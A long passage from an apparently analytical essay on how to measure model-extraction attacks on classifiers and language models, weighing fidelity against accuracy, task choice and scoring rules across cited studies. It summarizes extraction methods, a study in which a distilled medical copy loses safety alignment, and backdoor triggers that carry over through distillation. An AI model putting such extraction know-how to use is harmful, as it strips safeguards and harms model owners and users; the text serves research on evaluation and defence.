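In one simulation, the victim deliberately distorts some of its answers, so that they match its real model only 86 percent of the time, yet the copy trained on them matches the real model 92 percent of the time. In a second simulation, with different queries and a milder distortion, the answers match 98 percent of the time and the copy 90 percent. The victim in both simulations is a flat boundary through three-dimensional space, with no separate right answer to measure its accuracy against. A victim in real use could make mistakes. If it were 70 percent accurate, a copy that agreed with it 92 percent of the time could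 be anywhere from 62 to 78 percent accurate.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, use the same formula to design a defence against extraction, except that Q is the distribution of the attacker's queries. This takes the measure further from usefulness, because some attackers query an image classifier with synthetic pictures, and a copy could agree with the victim on all of those and still fail on real photographs. In their experiments, they instead measure the copy's accuracy on standard test images, which is much closer to U.

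They also define the defender's utility as agreement, in this case between the defended model and the original. On CIFAR-10, the defended model was more accurate than the original, at 95.46 percent against 94.91. Honest users would welcome that, but every mistake the defended model corrects lowers its measured utility.

One copy can match the victim more closely than another and still be less accurate. Suppose the victim is right on 90 percent of tasks, one copy reproduces all its answers, and another copy gets every task right. The first has an agreement utility of 1 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the second has these figures reversed. A researcher who ranked attacks by agreement would pick the first copy, even though a thief would want the second.

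Agreement is still the right measure in some cases. Xian and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where the market data are public and the firm's secret is its rule for acting on them. The more closely a copy reproduces the rule, the more of the secret has leaked, even if the rule loses money. Agreement also suits someone who wants to predict the victim's decisions, such as a broker trying to learn which loan applications a bank's model will approve. The broker needs the copy to match the bank's decisions, even the unwise ones.

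*Model Privacy*, a later framework from the same university, adds that attacker and defender may care about different inputs. An attacker who wants one skill will judge the copy only on inputs that require that skill, while the provider may average over all possible inputs. The provider's measure can then indicate good protection even though the attacker has copied the skill they wanted.

### Faithful copies that behave differently

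Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, asked whether high fidelity guarantees that a copy will behave like its victim in use. They trained victims on three prediction tasks from US census data, three kinds of medical image and one set of financial sentences, and copied each victim with two extraction methods. They then made variants of every copy by randomly switching off between 1 and 10 percent of its units, with 5,000 variants for each of ten settings, or 500 for the sentence classifier.

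They report two measures of how much the variants differ. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single variant disagrees with the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one variant disagrees with it.

On chest X-rays, fidelity to the victim stayed near 96 percent and discrepancy stayed below 4.4 percent, but ambiguity rose from about 30 percent to over 70 percent as the researchers switched off more units. In the copies that predicted income, switching off at most 3 percent of units led to discrepancy of 8 to 10 percent and ambiguity of 20 to 74 percent.

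Discrepancy is a better guide than ambiguity to what might go wrong, because an attacker deploys only one copy. In the task of predicting whether people had moved house, ambiguity reached 100 percent while discrepancy stayed near zero. With many variants, ambiguity can be this high even if each variant differs little from the reference. If each of 5,000 variants differed from the reference on a random 0.1 percent of people, over 99 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one of them.

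Fidelity can also hide disagreements that are concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to a minority, and a copy of a loan model agrees with its victim on 950 of the 1,000. If all 50 disagreements involve minority applicants, the copy's fidelity is still 95 percent even though it decides differently from the victim for half of that group.

Baltz and colleagues looked for such effects in the census tasks by comparing predictions for white and Black people. One of their measures, statistical parity, is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Another, equal opportunity, is the same gap among people for whom a positive prediction would be correct. Both differed between variants. In the results section, they report more variation for income and employment than for moving house, but in the discussion they name income and moving house as the tasks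 with the most variation.

The study shows that copies with similar fidelity can still differ in ways that matter, but it doesn't show how often separate thefts would produce such differences, because all the variants came from damaging one copy per attack and dataset. Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because the copy and victim had the same architecture and the variants all stay close to a single copy. They also didn't compare these variants with variants of the victim, which might have differed from one another just as much.

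The result also doesn't make a copy less valuable to a thief. Baltz and colleagues say the result casts doubt on whether a faithful copy is equivalent to its victim in practice, and they are right about individual decisions. But a copy that disagrees with the victim on 4 percent of X-rays could be better or worse at diagnosis, and the only way to find out is to count how many X-rays each model diagnoses correctly.

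### What papers leave out

Papers on stealing image classifiers often don't report enough to separate usefulness from resemblance. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found no measure that all of them reported, and fidelity was often missing. Few of the papers explicitly defined what their attacker knew and wanted, and some of those that did included experiments that didn't fit the definition.

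Transferability scores are especially hard to compare. Twelve papers reported them, with image alterations ranging in size from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger alterations fool models more easily, so a high score may reflect the size of the alteration more than the quality of the copy.

The names of the measures add to the confusion. Zhao and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean fidelity, or how well a copy mimics the victim's predictions. A reader who mistakes it for task accuracy could misjudge the copy's task accuracy by as much as the victim's error rate.

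Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity alongside accuracy and leaving standard test sets unchanged so that others can compare results. Two unrelated models can agree on most tasks simply because both are good at them, so they are too generous in calling fidelity the more self-explanatory measure.

Publishing the counts behind the scores would help more. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, both models were right on 780, only the victim on 120, only the copy on 20, and neither on 80. The copy's fidelity is between 78 and 86 percent, depending on how many of those 80 tasks got the same wrong answer from both models. With that number and the four counts, a reader could work out both scores and see how many of the victim's mistakes the copy had inherited.

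### Which motive needs which measure

Jagielski and Papernot match accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance. Reconnaissance covers several aims, though, and they call for fidelity on different inputs.

| What the attacker wants to do | Measure | Inputs to test |
|---|---|---|
| Use or sell the copy | Utility U | Benign tasks |
| Find inputs that fool the victim | Fidelity and transferability | Slightly altered inputs |
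| Learn whether a record was in the victim's training data | Fidelity, including the victim's confidence | Natural data, including unusual cases |
| Study what the victim has learned internally | Functional equivalence | Every possible input |
| Predict the victim's decisions | Fidelity | The cases that the victim will decide |

A thief who wants to sell the copy may also need some fidelity. If the buyers' software is built for the victim's answer format, an equally accurate copy that formats its answers differently will break it. The thief can include this in U by testing the copy inside that software and counting any answer the software can't read as a failure.

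Thieves may also measure fidelity because it requires no answer key, only the victim's responses, which they have already collected. This works well on easy tasks, where the victim is nearly always right. On the hardest tasks, which may be the reason for stealing a leading model, the victim is wrong more often, and high fidelity could mean that the copy has learned the victim's mistakes.

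## Choosing the task distribution

A copy that translates well but can't do arithmetic has high utility on one task distribution and low utility on another. The tester chooses the distribution, often just by downloading a benchmark, and that choice can change the measured utility more than improving the attack would.

### Four distributions

Suppose a company copies a medical model so it can sell hospitals software that drafts discharge letters. The victim model was trained on web pages and medical journals. The company queries it with old exam questions, because those are free to download, and a tester scores the copy on other exam questions. The victim's training data, the attacker's queries, the test tasks and the tasks in use are four different distributions. In the utility formula, D is the distribution of tasks in use, in this case drafting discharge letters. The test tasks matter only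 as a sample of D, and exam questions are a poor sample of it.

Papers on image classifiers often take the victim's training data, the attacker's queries, and the test data from one public collection, and use the test data to represent real use. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by how closely the attacker's data matches the victim's training data. "Original" data has the same distribution as the training data, "problem-domain" data shows the same kinds of subject but comes from a different source, "non-problem-domain" data shows other subjects, and "data-free" attacks use no real data. This classification doesn't cover the gap between the test data and real use.

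Zhang and colleagues give the victim's training data, the attacker's data, the queries and the task distribution separate symbols, and their experiments show how much queries and tasks can differ. Their victim sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories. They removed eight categories from the attacker's pictures, leaving only shirts and bags, and the copy still recognised 68.7 percent of the items in the missing categories. The victim returned a probability for every category, so its answer to a picture of a shirt also contained information about coats. When the researchers also removed every picture that the victim considered more than 10 percent likely to be in a missing category, the copy recognised 16.9 percent of those items. In another test the attacker sent only handwritten digits, and the copy classified 66.7 percent of the clothing correctly.

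A tester can't tell what a copy is good for from the queries alone. Queries that resemble the tasks do help, though, so an attacker with access to such data has an advantage. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) compared several sources of images, with a query budget no larger than the victim's training set. For every victim, the best copies were trained on the same kind of data as the victim. Copies trained on real images of the same kinds of object from another collection came next, followed by copies trained on artificial images.

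### Testing a copy on what it practised

To check progress, an attacker usually holds back some of the collected data and tests the copy on it. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the score on this held-out data was very close to the score on the standard test when the attacker's images came from the same collection as the test images. An attacker whose queries come from elsewhere can't assume the two scores will be close.

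The size of the error is easy to write down. Divide the tasks into kinds, and let u_k be the copy's score on kind k, t_k that kind's share of the test, and w_k its share of real use. Then

test score − utility = Σ_k (t_k − w_k) u_k

A test overestimates the copy's utility if it gives extra weight to the kinds of task the copy does well, which are likely to be the kinds it was trained on.

Suppose a copy trained on billing questions gets 90 percent of them right, but only 50 percent of the other questions that customers ask. If billing accounts for 30 percent of real use, the copy's utility is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50, or 62 percent. If the victim scores 90 percent on everything, the copy's relative utility is 62/90, or 0.69, but a test made up of billing questions would put it at 1.00. A longer test of the same kind would make the tester more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

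The formula assumes that the copy answers billing questions equally well in the test and in use. If real customers write less clearly than the people who wrote the test, the estimate will have a further error that no reweighting can correct.

### When test items leak into training

Sharing individual questions between the attacker's queries and the test is worse than sharing only the type of question, because the copy can memorise the answers. If the victim trained on the test, the copy may pick up some of the answers even if the attacker never queries the victim with test questions.

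Mansurov, Sakip and Aji demonstrated this in *Data Laundering* (2024) with GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. They trained a teacher on the test questions until it scored 95 percent. They then trained a student, a tiny two-layer language model, on the probabilities the teacher gave to answers on a separate set of medical exam questions. The student scored 73.9 percent on GPQA, close to the 77.3 percent of OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. Without the teacher, the same student scored 25.8 percent, about chance. When they replaced the medical questions with a reading-comprehension test, the student still scored 69.2 percent on GPQA.

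That student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also tried text alone. They trained teachers on a version of GPQA that includes the test items, then trained students on either 3,000 of a teacher's answers to general questions or 3,000 number sequences it had written. Across four students, GPQA scores rose by an average of 4.8 points with the general answers and 3.2 points with the numbers.

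The result for numbers is remarkable if it is real, but the evidence is thin. The test has 198 questions, so 3.2 points is about six questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Most of the results also come from a single training run. For one student, the researchers added a control teacher that had never trained on GPQA. Numbers from that teacher produced a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 from the contaminated teacher. The evidence for the general answers is stronger, since the control teacher produced no gain and the contaminated one produced a gain of 5.1 points.

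On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, training on only the ARC teacher's numbers raised the same student's score from 50.0 to 56.3 percent, while training on the control teacher's numbers lowered it to 47.4 percent. The ARC teacher had trained on practice questions, not on the test itself, so the gain is a transferred skill and counts as utility. The researchers are right to separate this case from one where the teacher trained on the test, but a tester who sees only a higher score can't tell the two apart.

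Even a small leak of test data can improve a student model's results. *Training on the Test Model* (2024), which studies models that rank search results, found significant gains in students when leaked test data made up less than 0.1 percent of the training examples.

Relative utility doesn't correct for test questions that leaked into the victim's training data, because the leak can raise the victim's score and the copy's by different amounts. Searching the attacker's data for test questions won't reveal the leak, since the questions aren't there. The safest test uses tasks written after the victim finished training.

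### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose an attacker has two copies. Copy A scores 85 on school mathematics and 40 on medical questions, and copy B scores 70 and 65. If mathematics has weight w and medicine has the rest, their utilities are

U_A = 85w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 45w

U_B = 70w + 65(1 − w) = 65 + 5w

| Weight of mathematics | Copy A | Copy B | Better copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 69 | A |
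| 62.5% | 68.1 | 68.1 | tie |
| 40% | 58 | 67 | B |

The two copies tie when 40w = 25. In general, they tie when w, the weight for mathematics, equals B's lead in medicine divided by the sum of the two leads, here 25/(15 + 25). If one copy is better at both subjects, it ranks higher whatever the weights.

Dividing by the victim's score leaves the copies in the same order on each test, because both have the same victim, so it can't show which copy is better overall. A plain average can't settle this either, because it is also a choice of weights. With one test in each subject, the average puts B ahead by 67.5 to 62.5. If the tester adds a second mathematics test on which each copy scores the same as it did on the first, A leads by 70 to 68.3, although neither copy has changed. Pooling all the questions instead gives the most weight to the longest test.

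### Narrow tests in recent studies

In *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) extracted skills from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo into Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, LoRD, has the copy write pairs of answers and uses the victim's answer to help determine which one to reinforce. They used only 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for each of the other tasks below. BLEU-4, the measure in most rows, counts matching phrases of up to four words. The last column was calculated from the published scores.

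| Task | Measure | Victim | Starting model | Copy | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | BLEU-4 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.8 | 0.82 |
| Finnish to English | BLEU-4 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 19.6 | 0.78 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | Accuracy | 82.8 | 62.2 | 78.5 | 0.95 |
| Questions into database queries (WikiSQL) | BLEU-4 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 20.4 | 0.84 |
| Data into sentences (E2E NLG) | BLEU-4 | 19.1 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 1.06 |
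| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | BLEU-4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.56 |

Relative utility ranges from 0.56 to 1.06 across tasks, even with the same method, victim and starting model. The scoring function explains some of this variation, since the copy's summaries are much closer to the victim's when scored on meaning. Liang and colleagues calculate the same ratio but call it "fidelity", although it compares both models with reference answers rather than with each other. They write in their introduction that the copy is 0 to 3 points behind the victim on translation and question answering, but the gap on PIQA is 4.3 points.

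Each row describes a different copy. The researchers trained each copy on one dataset and scored it on that dataset's own task, so the column's average wouldn't describe any actual model. The results also don't show whether the copy that learned German got better or worse at writing database queries. The researchers didn't need to measure this, since they set out to prove that an attacker can copy a skill within a given domain, but a buyer who wants a general assistant would need to know it.

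Even "translation" is too broad. Liang and colleagues repeated the attack with seven starting models of between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The copies improved steadily with size on German but showed no steady improvement on Russian below 30 billion parameters, and the 30-billion-parameter copy did worse on Russian than a 1.3-billion-parameter copy did on German. A tester who puts "translation, 20 percent" into D without naming the languages leaves out most of what determines the score.

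Li, Yuan and colleagues tested each copy more broadly in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026). Their attack targeted two whole fields, medicine and finance, with 500 queries, and generated its own questions as it ran. They made copies from two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and scored them on three existing benchmarks in each field. All the scores below are percentages of correct answers.

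| Benchmark | Victim | Llama before | Llama copy | Gemma before | Gemma copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 75.5 | 49.0 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 80.1 | 55.3 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 67.3 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 64.9 | 24.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 44.5 |
| FOMC (central bank policy) | 67.1 | 41.0 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 54.2 |
| HeadLine (financial headlines) | 88.3 | 78.7 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
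| FPB (sentiment in financial reports) | 73.0 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 41.9 | 68.5 |

Here the gains did carry over to some tasks outside the training data, because the attack didn't take its questions from the benchmarks. A copy trained on explanations of medical terms got better at exam questions. But each copy was tested only in the field that the attack targeted, so we don't know whether a medical copy also improved in other fields, such as finance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a few classification-style tasks can't represent broader reasoning or long answers. It's also unclear which model was the victim, because the results name "ChatGPT-4.1" while the description of the experiment lists Llama models tuned for each field.

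The two medical copies are a real example of a reversed ranking. Gemma's copy leads by 2.6 points on exam questions, and Llama's leads by 7.6 points on research abstracts. If D contains only those two benchmarks, the copies tie when exams have about 75 percent of the weight. An attacker deciding which copy to keep would need to know whether the customers are students or researchers.

The weights also affect which attack looks best. The new attack beat Model Leeching, the older method that keeps only bare answers, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was ChemProt with the Llama copy, where Model Leeching scored 44.7 and the new attack 43.1. If D consisted of ChemProt and PubMedQA, where the new attack led by only 0.6 points, Model Leeching would score higher overall once ChemProt had more than about 27 percent of the weight. Differences this small are close to the variation between runs,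 so they are weak evidence for preferring either attack.

### What a benign distribution leaves out

D contains no harmful requests, so a copy can become much more willing to answer them while its utility stays the same. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, looked for this in a copy of Meditron-7B, an open medical model. They sent Meditron-7B 48,000 ordinary medical questions, trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the responses and kept others for testing. They then gave two sets of harmful requests, one of 50 and one of 5,000, to Meditron-7B, the copy and Llama 3 8B as it was before this training. An automatic classifier labeled each response as safe or unsafe.

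| Measure | Victim | Base model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the victim's benign answers (BERTScore) | – | 0.495 | 0.416 |
| Similarity to the victim's benign answers (cosine) | – | 0.320 | 0.348 |
| Unsafe responses, 50 requests | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Unsafe responses, 5,000 requests | 48.9% | 47.7% | 65.3% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that "task utility transfers, while alignment collapses". The copy may well have become better at medicine, but their figures can't show that it did. They report no accuracy on medical questions for any of the three models, although they drew their questions from sets such as MedQA that come with answer keys. They report only similarity to the victim, and by BERTScore the base model, which had never seen the victim's answers, was more similar to the victim than the copy was. Their discussion cites a BERTScore of 0.541 between the copy and the victim,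 but in their results that is the score between the copy and its own base model.

The evidence that the copy became less safe is stronger, though it also has problems. On the 50 requests, the copy gave 10 more unsafe responses than the victim, and their labels differed on only 10 requests, so the copy must have been the unsafe one each time. The 5,000 requests are variants of a much smaller set, so they are less informative than 5,000 independent tests, but the 16-point gap is wide.

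The classifier's absolute rates are harder to trust. The victim gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of the 50 requests, yet the classifier marked 66 percent of its responses as unsafe, so it must have flagged many responses that Jahan and Sun counted as refusals. An appendix also lists 2,556 unsafe responses for the victim, 1,736 for the copy and 2,617 for the base model, which would make the copy the safest of the three. These totals equal the numbers of safe responses implied by the main results, so the appendix most likely mislabelled them.

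Copying doesn't always make a model less safe. Liang and colleagues also ran their attack on two datasets about safe conversation and scored the resulting models for toxicity, where lower is better. On one dataset, the starting model scored 14.2, a copy made by ordinary training scored 8.3 and the LoRD copy scored 6.5. Their queries covered the safe behaviour, whereas Jahan and Sun's copy learned only from answers to ordinary questions and so had few examples of refusals to learn from. This suggests that the choice of queries strongly affects whether a copy keeps the victim's caution, although the two studies used different victims and different measures.

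A test made of ordinary tasks can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In the 2026 study by Mansurov and colleagues, the teacher models refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Student models that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 5.5 percent of such requests, but one that learned from token probabilities refused 85.5 percent. That student refused only about 4 percent of requests without the trigger, so ordinary tasks would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

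Harmful requests don't belong in the task distribution D, but a tester can report the rate of unsafe responses alongside utility for the victim, the copy and the base model.

### When nobody knows the intended use

The most serious objection is that the tester doesn't know what the attacker wants the copy for. If D is supposed to represent the attacker's tasks, the tester has to guess them, and the utility figure depends on that guess.

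The queries sometimes suggest what the attacker will use the copy for, as with the focus on coding and agentic work in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. But attackers may query most heavily where their own model is weak, and then use the finished model for everything. Li and colleagues' attack is designed to keep choosing the questions that are hardest for the copy, so its queries reflect the copy's weaknesses more than the tasks anyone needs it for.

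A better approach is to publish the score for each kind of task, so that readers can apply their own weights, and to report the range of utility across plausible weights. Utility is a weighted average, so it always lies between the copy's lowest and highest scores. For the Llama copy in medicine, that range is 43.1 to 74.9 percent, which is too wide to be much use. If each of the three benchmarks must have at least 20 percent of the weight, the range narrows to 53.2 to 66.0 percent.

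Some conclusions hold whatever the weights are. The same copy improved on its starting model by 13.0 points on MedQA, 18.4 on ChemProt and 19.6 on PubMedQA, so for any mixture of the three, the improvement is between 13.0 and 19.6 points and the relative utility is between 0.66 and 0.94. Someone who needs to know only whether the attack improved the model at these tasks doesn't need to agree on D.

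A tester who thinks that mathematics makes up between 40 and 80 percent of use would report 58 to 76 for copy A and 67 to 69 for copy B. The difference ranges from 9 points in B's favour to 7 in A's, so the ranking is undecided. Evidence that mathematics makes up at least 65 percent of use would put A ahead. An attacker who plans to sell the copy to strangers may be just as uncertain as the tester about how it will be used, and might sensibly prefer B, which never scores much below 67.

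The range covers only the kinds of task that somebody tested. If the hospitals in the first example want discharge letters and every test consists of exam questions, the copied model's score on the letters could fall outside the range. The only remedy is to collect some letters and grade them.

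## Choosing the scoring function

After choosing the tasks, a tester must decide how to turn each answer into a number. Two testers can report different utilities for the same set of answers if one accepts only the reference answer and the other gives partial credit for close ones. Under some scoring functions, a copy of little practical use can score almost as high as the victim model.

### Six common rules

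| Scoring rule | What earns a high score | How a copy of little use can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reference answer, word for word | It gives short factual answers and can do nothing else |
| Word overlap | Words that also occur in the reference | It gets only the decisive word wrong |
| Perplexity | A high probability for each token of a given text | It predicts routine tokens well and important ones badly |
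| Program tests | Code that passes the tests | Its code fails on cases that nobody tested |
| Human preference | Answers that raters like at least as much as another model's | It sounds confident, and the raters don't check the facts |
| Grading by another model | Answers that fit the grader's instructions | The instructions leave out correctness |

Exact match and word overlap suit questions with short answers. The usual overlap score, F1, combines precision, the share of the copy's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the copy's answer:

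F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) tested a copy of ChatGPT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage. The copy scored 75 on exact match and 87 on F1, and ChatGPT scored 74 and 87. The copy did as well as ChatGPT on both metrics, although the researchers had trained it only to pick answers out of passages.

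The 12 points between the copy's two scores come from answers that overlap with the reference without matching it. Some of these deserve credit. If the reference is "4 July 1776", the answer "July 1776" gets an F1 of 0.8 but an exact-match score of 0. But the wrong date "4 July 1767" still gets an F1 of 0.67. The problem is worse in longer answers. If the reference is "the bank did not approve the loan", an answer that only leaves out "not" scores 0.92.

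Perplexity doesn't require the copy to write anything. The tester feeds it a reference text of T tokens and calculates

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the copy gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 means that the copy was certain of every token. Consider a worked solution of 100 tokens in which one token is the final total. A copy that gives that token a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.16. A copy that gives the total 0.9 and every other token 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. The copy with the better perplexity will almost never state the right total.

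Researchers use perplexity because, unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly as a model's weights change. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative log-likelihood, from which perplexity is calculated, because designing its defence required a smooth measure of the copy's performance, but it reports its results as accuracy on mathematics problems.

Some testers reverse the measurement and use another model to score how predictable a model's own text is. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, did this with a victim whose defence altered its choice of words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one setting of the defence lowered the perplexity of the victim's solutions by 18 percent, while its accuracy fell from 88.9 to 26.5 percent. Perplexity probably fell because the solutions were repetitive, and repeated text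 is easy to predict. On a harder set of problems, repeated tokens made up 41 percent of that victim's text.

Program tests come closer to measuring use because they run the code. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) estimates it from several responses per question, on mathematics and science as well as code. Incomplete tests can let faulty code pass. For example, a sorting function that drops duplicates will pass if the tests only use lists without duplicates. Most tests also don't check whether the code is secure or maintainable.

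Checking only the final answer of a mathematics problem also misses errors in the reasoning. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, read 100 GSM8K solutions from a victim under two defences, without knowing which defence was used for each solution. The final answer was right in 82 of them, but only 67 also had reasoning that was correct, complete and consistent with the answer. The 82 percent score might be enough for an accountant who needs a total, but the score for a mathematics tutor should be 67 percent.

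A grading model can judge long answers that no simple rule can check, but its scores depend on what the tester asks it to grade. Hartman and colleagues had the model Qwen 3 8B rate the reasoning in solutions from 1 to 5, ignoring whether the final answer was correct. They then deleted up to 30 sentences from each solution but kept the final answer. On GSM8K, the average rating fell from 4.89 to 1.06 while accuracy stayed at 88.9 percent. Under the same instructions, a fluent solution with the wrong answer could earn a 5.

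### Copies that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether copies like these had gained ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

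The researchers trained three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this came from conversations that users had posted online, so the researchers didn't have to query ChatGPT for it. They also made a narrow dataset of about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

For the human ratings, 71 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it isn't the copy's win rate. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answers about 30 percent of the time.

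The benchmark scores were much worse. The copies trained on the broad collection of conversations did no better than their starting models on factual questions, programming problems or a general knowledge exam, and sometimes did worse. The percentages of exact matches on Natural Questions were as follows.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
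| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set of factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger model's relative utility started at 0.65, fell to 0.48 after the broad training and rose to 0.87 after the narrow training.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the conflict between the ratings and the benchmarks to the difference between style and factual accuracy. Training on more conversations made the 13-billion-parameter copy's answers look more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model did so 13 percent of the time and the final copy 81 percent of the time. Word overlap with ChatGPT's answers rose from 19.5 to 42.5, not far below the 49.2 between two answers from ChatGPT. In one example, the copy compared two machine-learning methods in a tidy, authoritative-sounding list that was wrong throughout. A crowd worker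 without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors. GPT-4, as a judge, showed the same trends as the crowd workers, so replacing people with a model didn't solve the problem.

This explanation is convincing, but the study changed the tasks as well as the scoring rule. The researchers removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, then counted programming among the skills the copies hadn't gained. The raters might have been right about the prompts they saw.

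Some of the drop on Natural Questions may also come from the format of the answers. Exact match penalises a chatty answer even if it contains the right name, and the broad collection was mostly chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training and the benchmarks. Copies trained on the narrow dataset learned to answer in a few words, as the test requires. Format could therefore explain some of the gap between 15 and 27, but the published scores don't show how much.

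### What reasoning traces changed

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating ChatGPT. Researchers later trained copies on reasoning traces and found gains on tests where a confident tone does not raise the score.

Dao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from an undefended 7-billion-parameter victim. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.5 percent to an average of 57.5 percent over three runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 9.7 to 14.1 percent in a single run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it rose from 25.6 to 51.2 percent. Guessing on MMLU earns about 25 percent, but the starting model probably knew more than its score suggests, so some of the gain may come from learning how to take the test.

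Training on the working matters more than training on the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the same kind of Llama model scored 57.7 percent on GSM8K after training on full traces, but 5.2 percent after training on final answers only. Dao and colleagues measured a much higher 43.5 percent with no such training. The two papers' tests may differ in other ways, but training on final answers probably taught the model to skip the working it needed. If so, the 52.5-point gap overstates how much the model learned from the traces.

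These results conflict less with the 2023 study than its title suggests. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that copying works for a narrow skill when the training data cover it, as they do when a copy is trained on solutions to mathematics problems and then tested on mathematics. Traces made the method work for multi-step problems, but the results don't show that a copy trained on mathematics also gains ChatGPT's general knowledge.

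### Making the copy state an answer

Reasoning traces also made scoring harder. A copy that learns from long traces writes long traces, so it may reach the testers' token limit for a response before it states an answer. It may also state the answer in the middle of a paragraph, where the grading program doesn't search for it.

Answer forcing deals with both problems. The tester lets the copy respond, then appends a fixed string that introduces a final answer. The grading program compares the copy's next few tokens with the reference answer. Dao and colleagues use a string that opens the box conventionally used for final results in mathematics. The raw score comes from the response without the added text.

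Hartman and colleagues report both scores for six copies of a 7-billion-parameter victim. Each copy began as a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and was tested on 2,480 MATH problems. The victim had one of two defences, and the attacker either took the first response to each problem or chose one of four responses using one of two rules, here called A and B.

| Victim's defence | Attacker's selection | Raw score (%) | Forced score (%) |
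|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentences | none | 9.80 | 11.85 |
| Deleted sentences | rule A | 10.12 | 11.94 |
| Deleted sentences | rule B | 7.82 | 9.03 |
| Altered word choice | none | 5.77 | 7.94 |
| Altered word choice | rule A | 8.35 | 10.97 |
| Altered word choice | rule B | 9.19 | 10.52 |

Forcing added between 1.2 and 2.6 points, and it raised the weakest copy's score by more than a third. Against the defence that altered word choice, rule B produced the better copy by the raw score, but rule A did by the forced score. The differences, 0.84 and 0.45 points, are no larger than the sampling error for two separate tests of this size, and each copy comes from a single training run, so the reversal is poor evidence for either rule. It does show that the choice of score can change the result of a close comparison.

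The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose a copy solves 60 of 100 problems but puts only 35 of its correct answers in the required form. Its raw score is 35 percent, and its forced score is 60 percent if forcing recovers the other 25. If the victim scores 80 percent either way, the copy's relative utility is 0.44 using raw scores and 0.75 using forced scores.

The raw score is right for someone whose software rejects any answer in the wrong form. But an attacker controls the copy and can add the forcing text to every request, or write a short program that finds the answer in the response. Such additions count as part of the model when measuring utility, so the copy's utility to this attacker is 60 percent. The forced score also better reflects what the copy has learned. A defence that cut the raw score from 60 to 35 percent but left the forced score at 60 would have damaged little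 besides the copy's formatting.

Forcing can also make a copy seem more capable than it is. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a copy that runs out of tokens on 40 percent of the questions will gain about 10 points from forcing even if it only guesses on those questions. A tester can estimate this effect by forcing the copy to answer without any working. Forcing does not help with a discharge letter or a computer program, where the whole response is the answer.

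### Single steps and whole tasks

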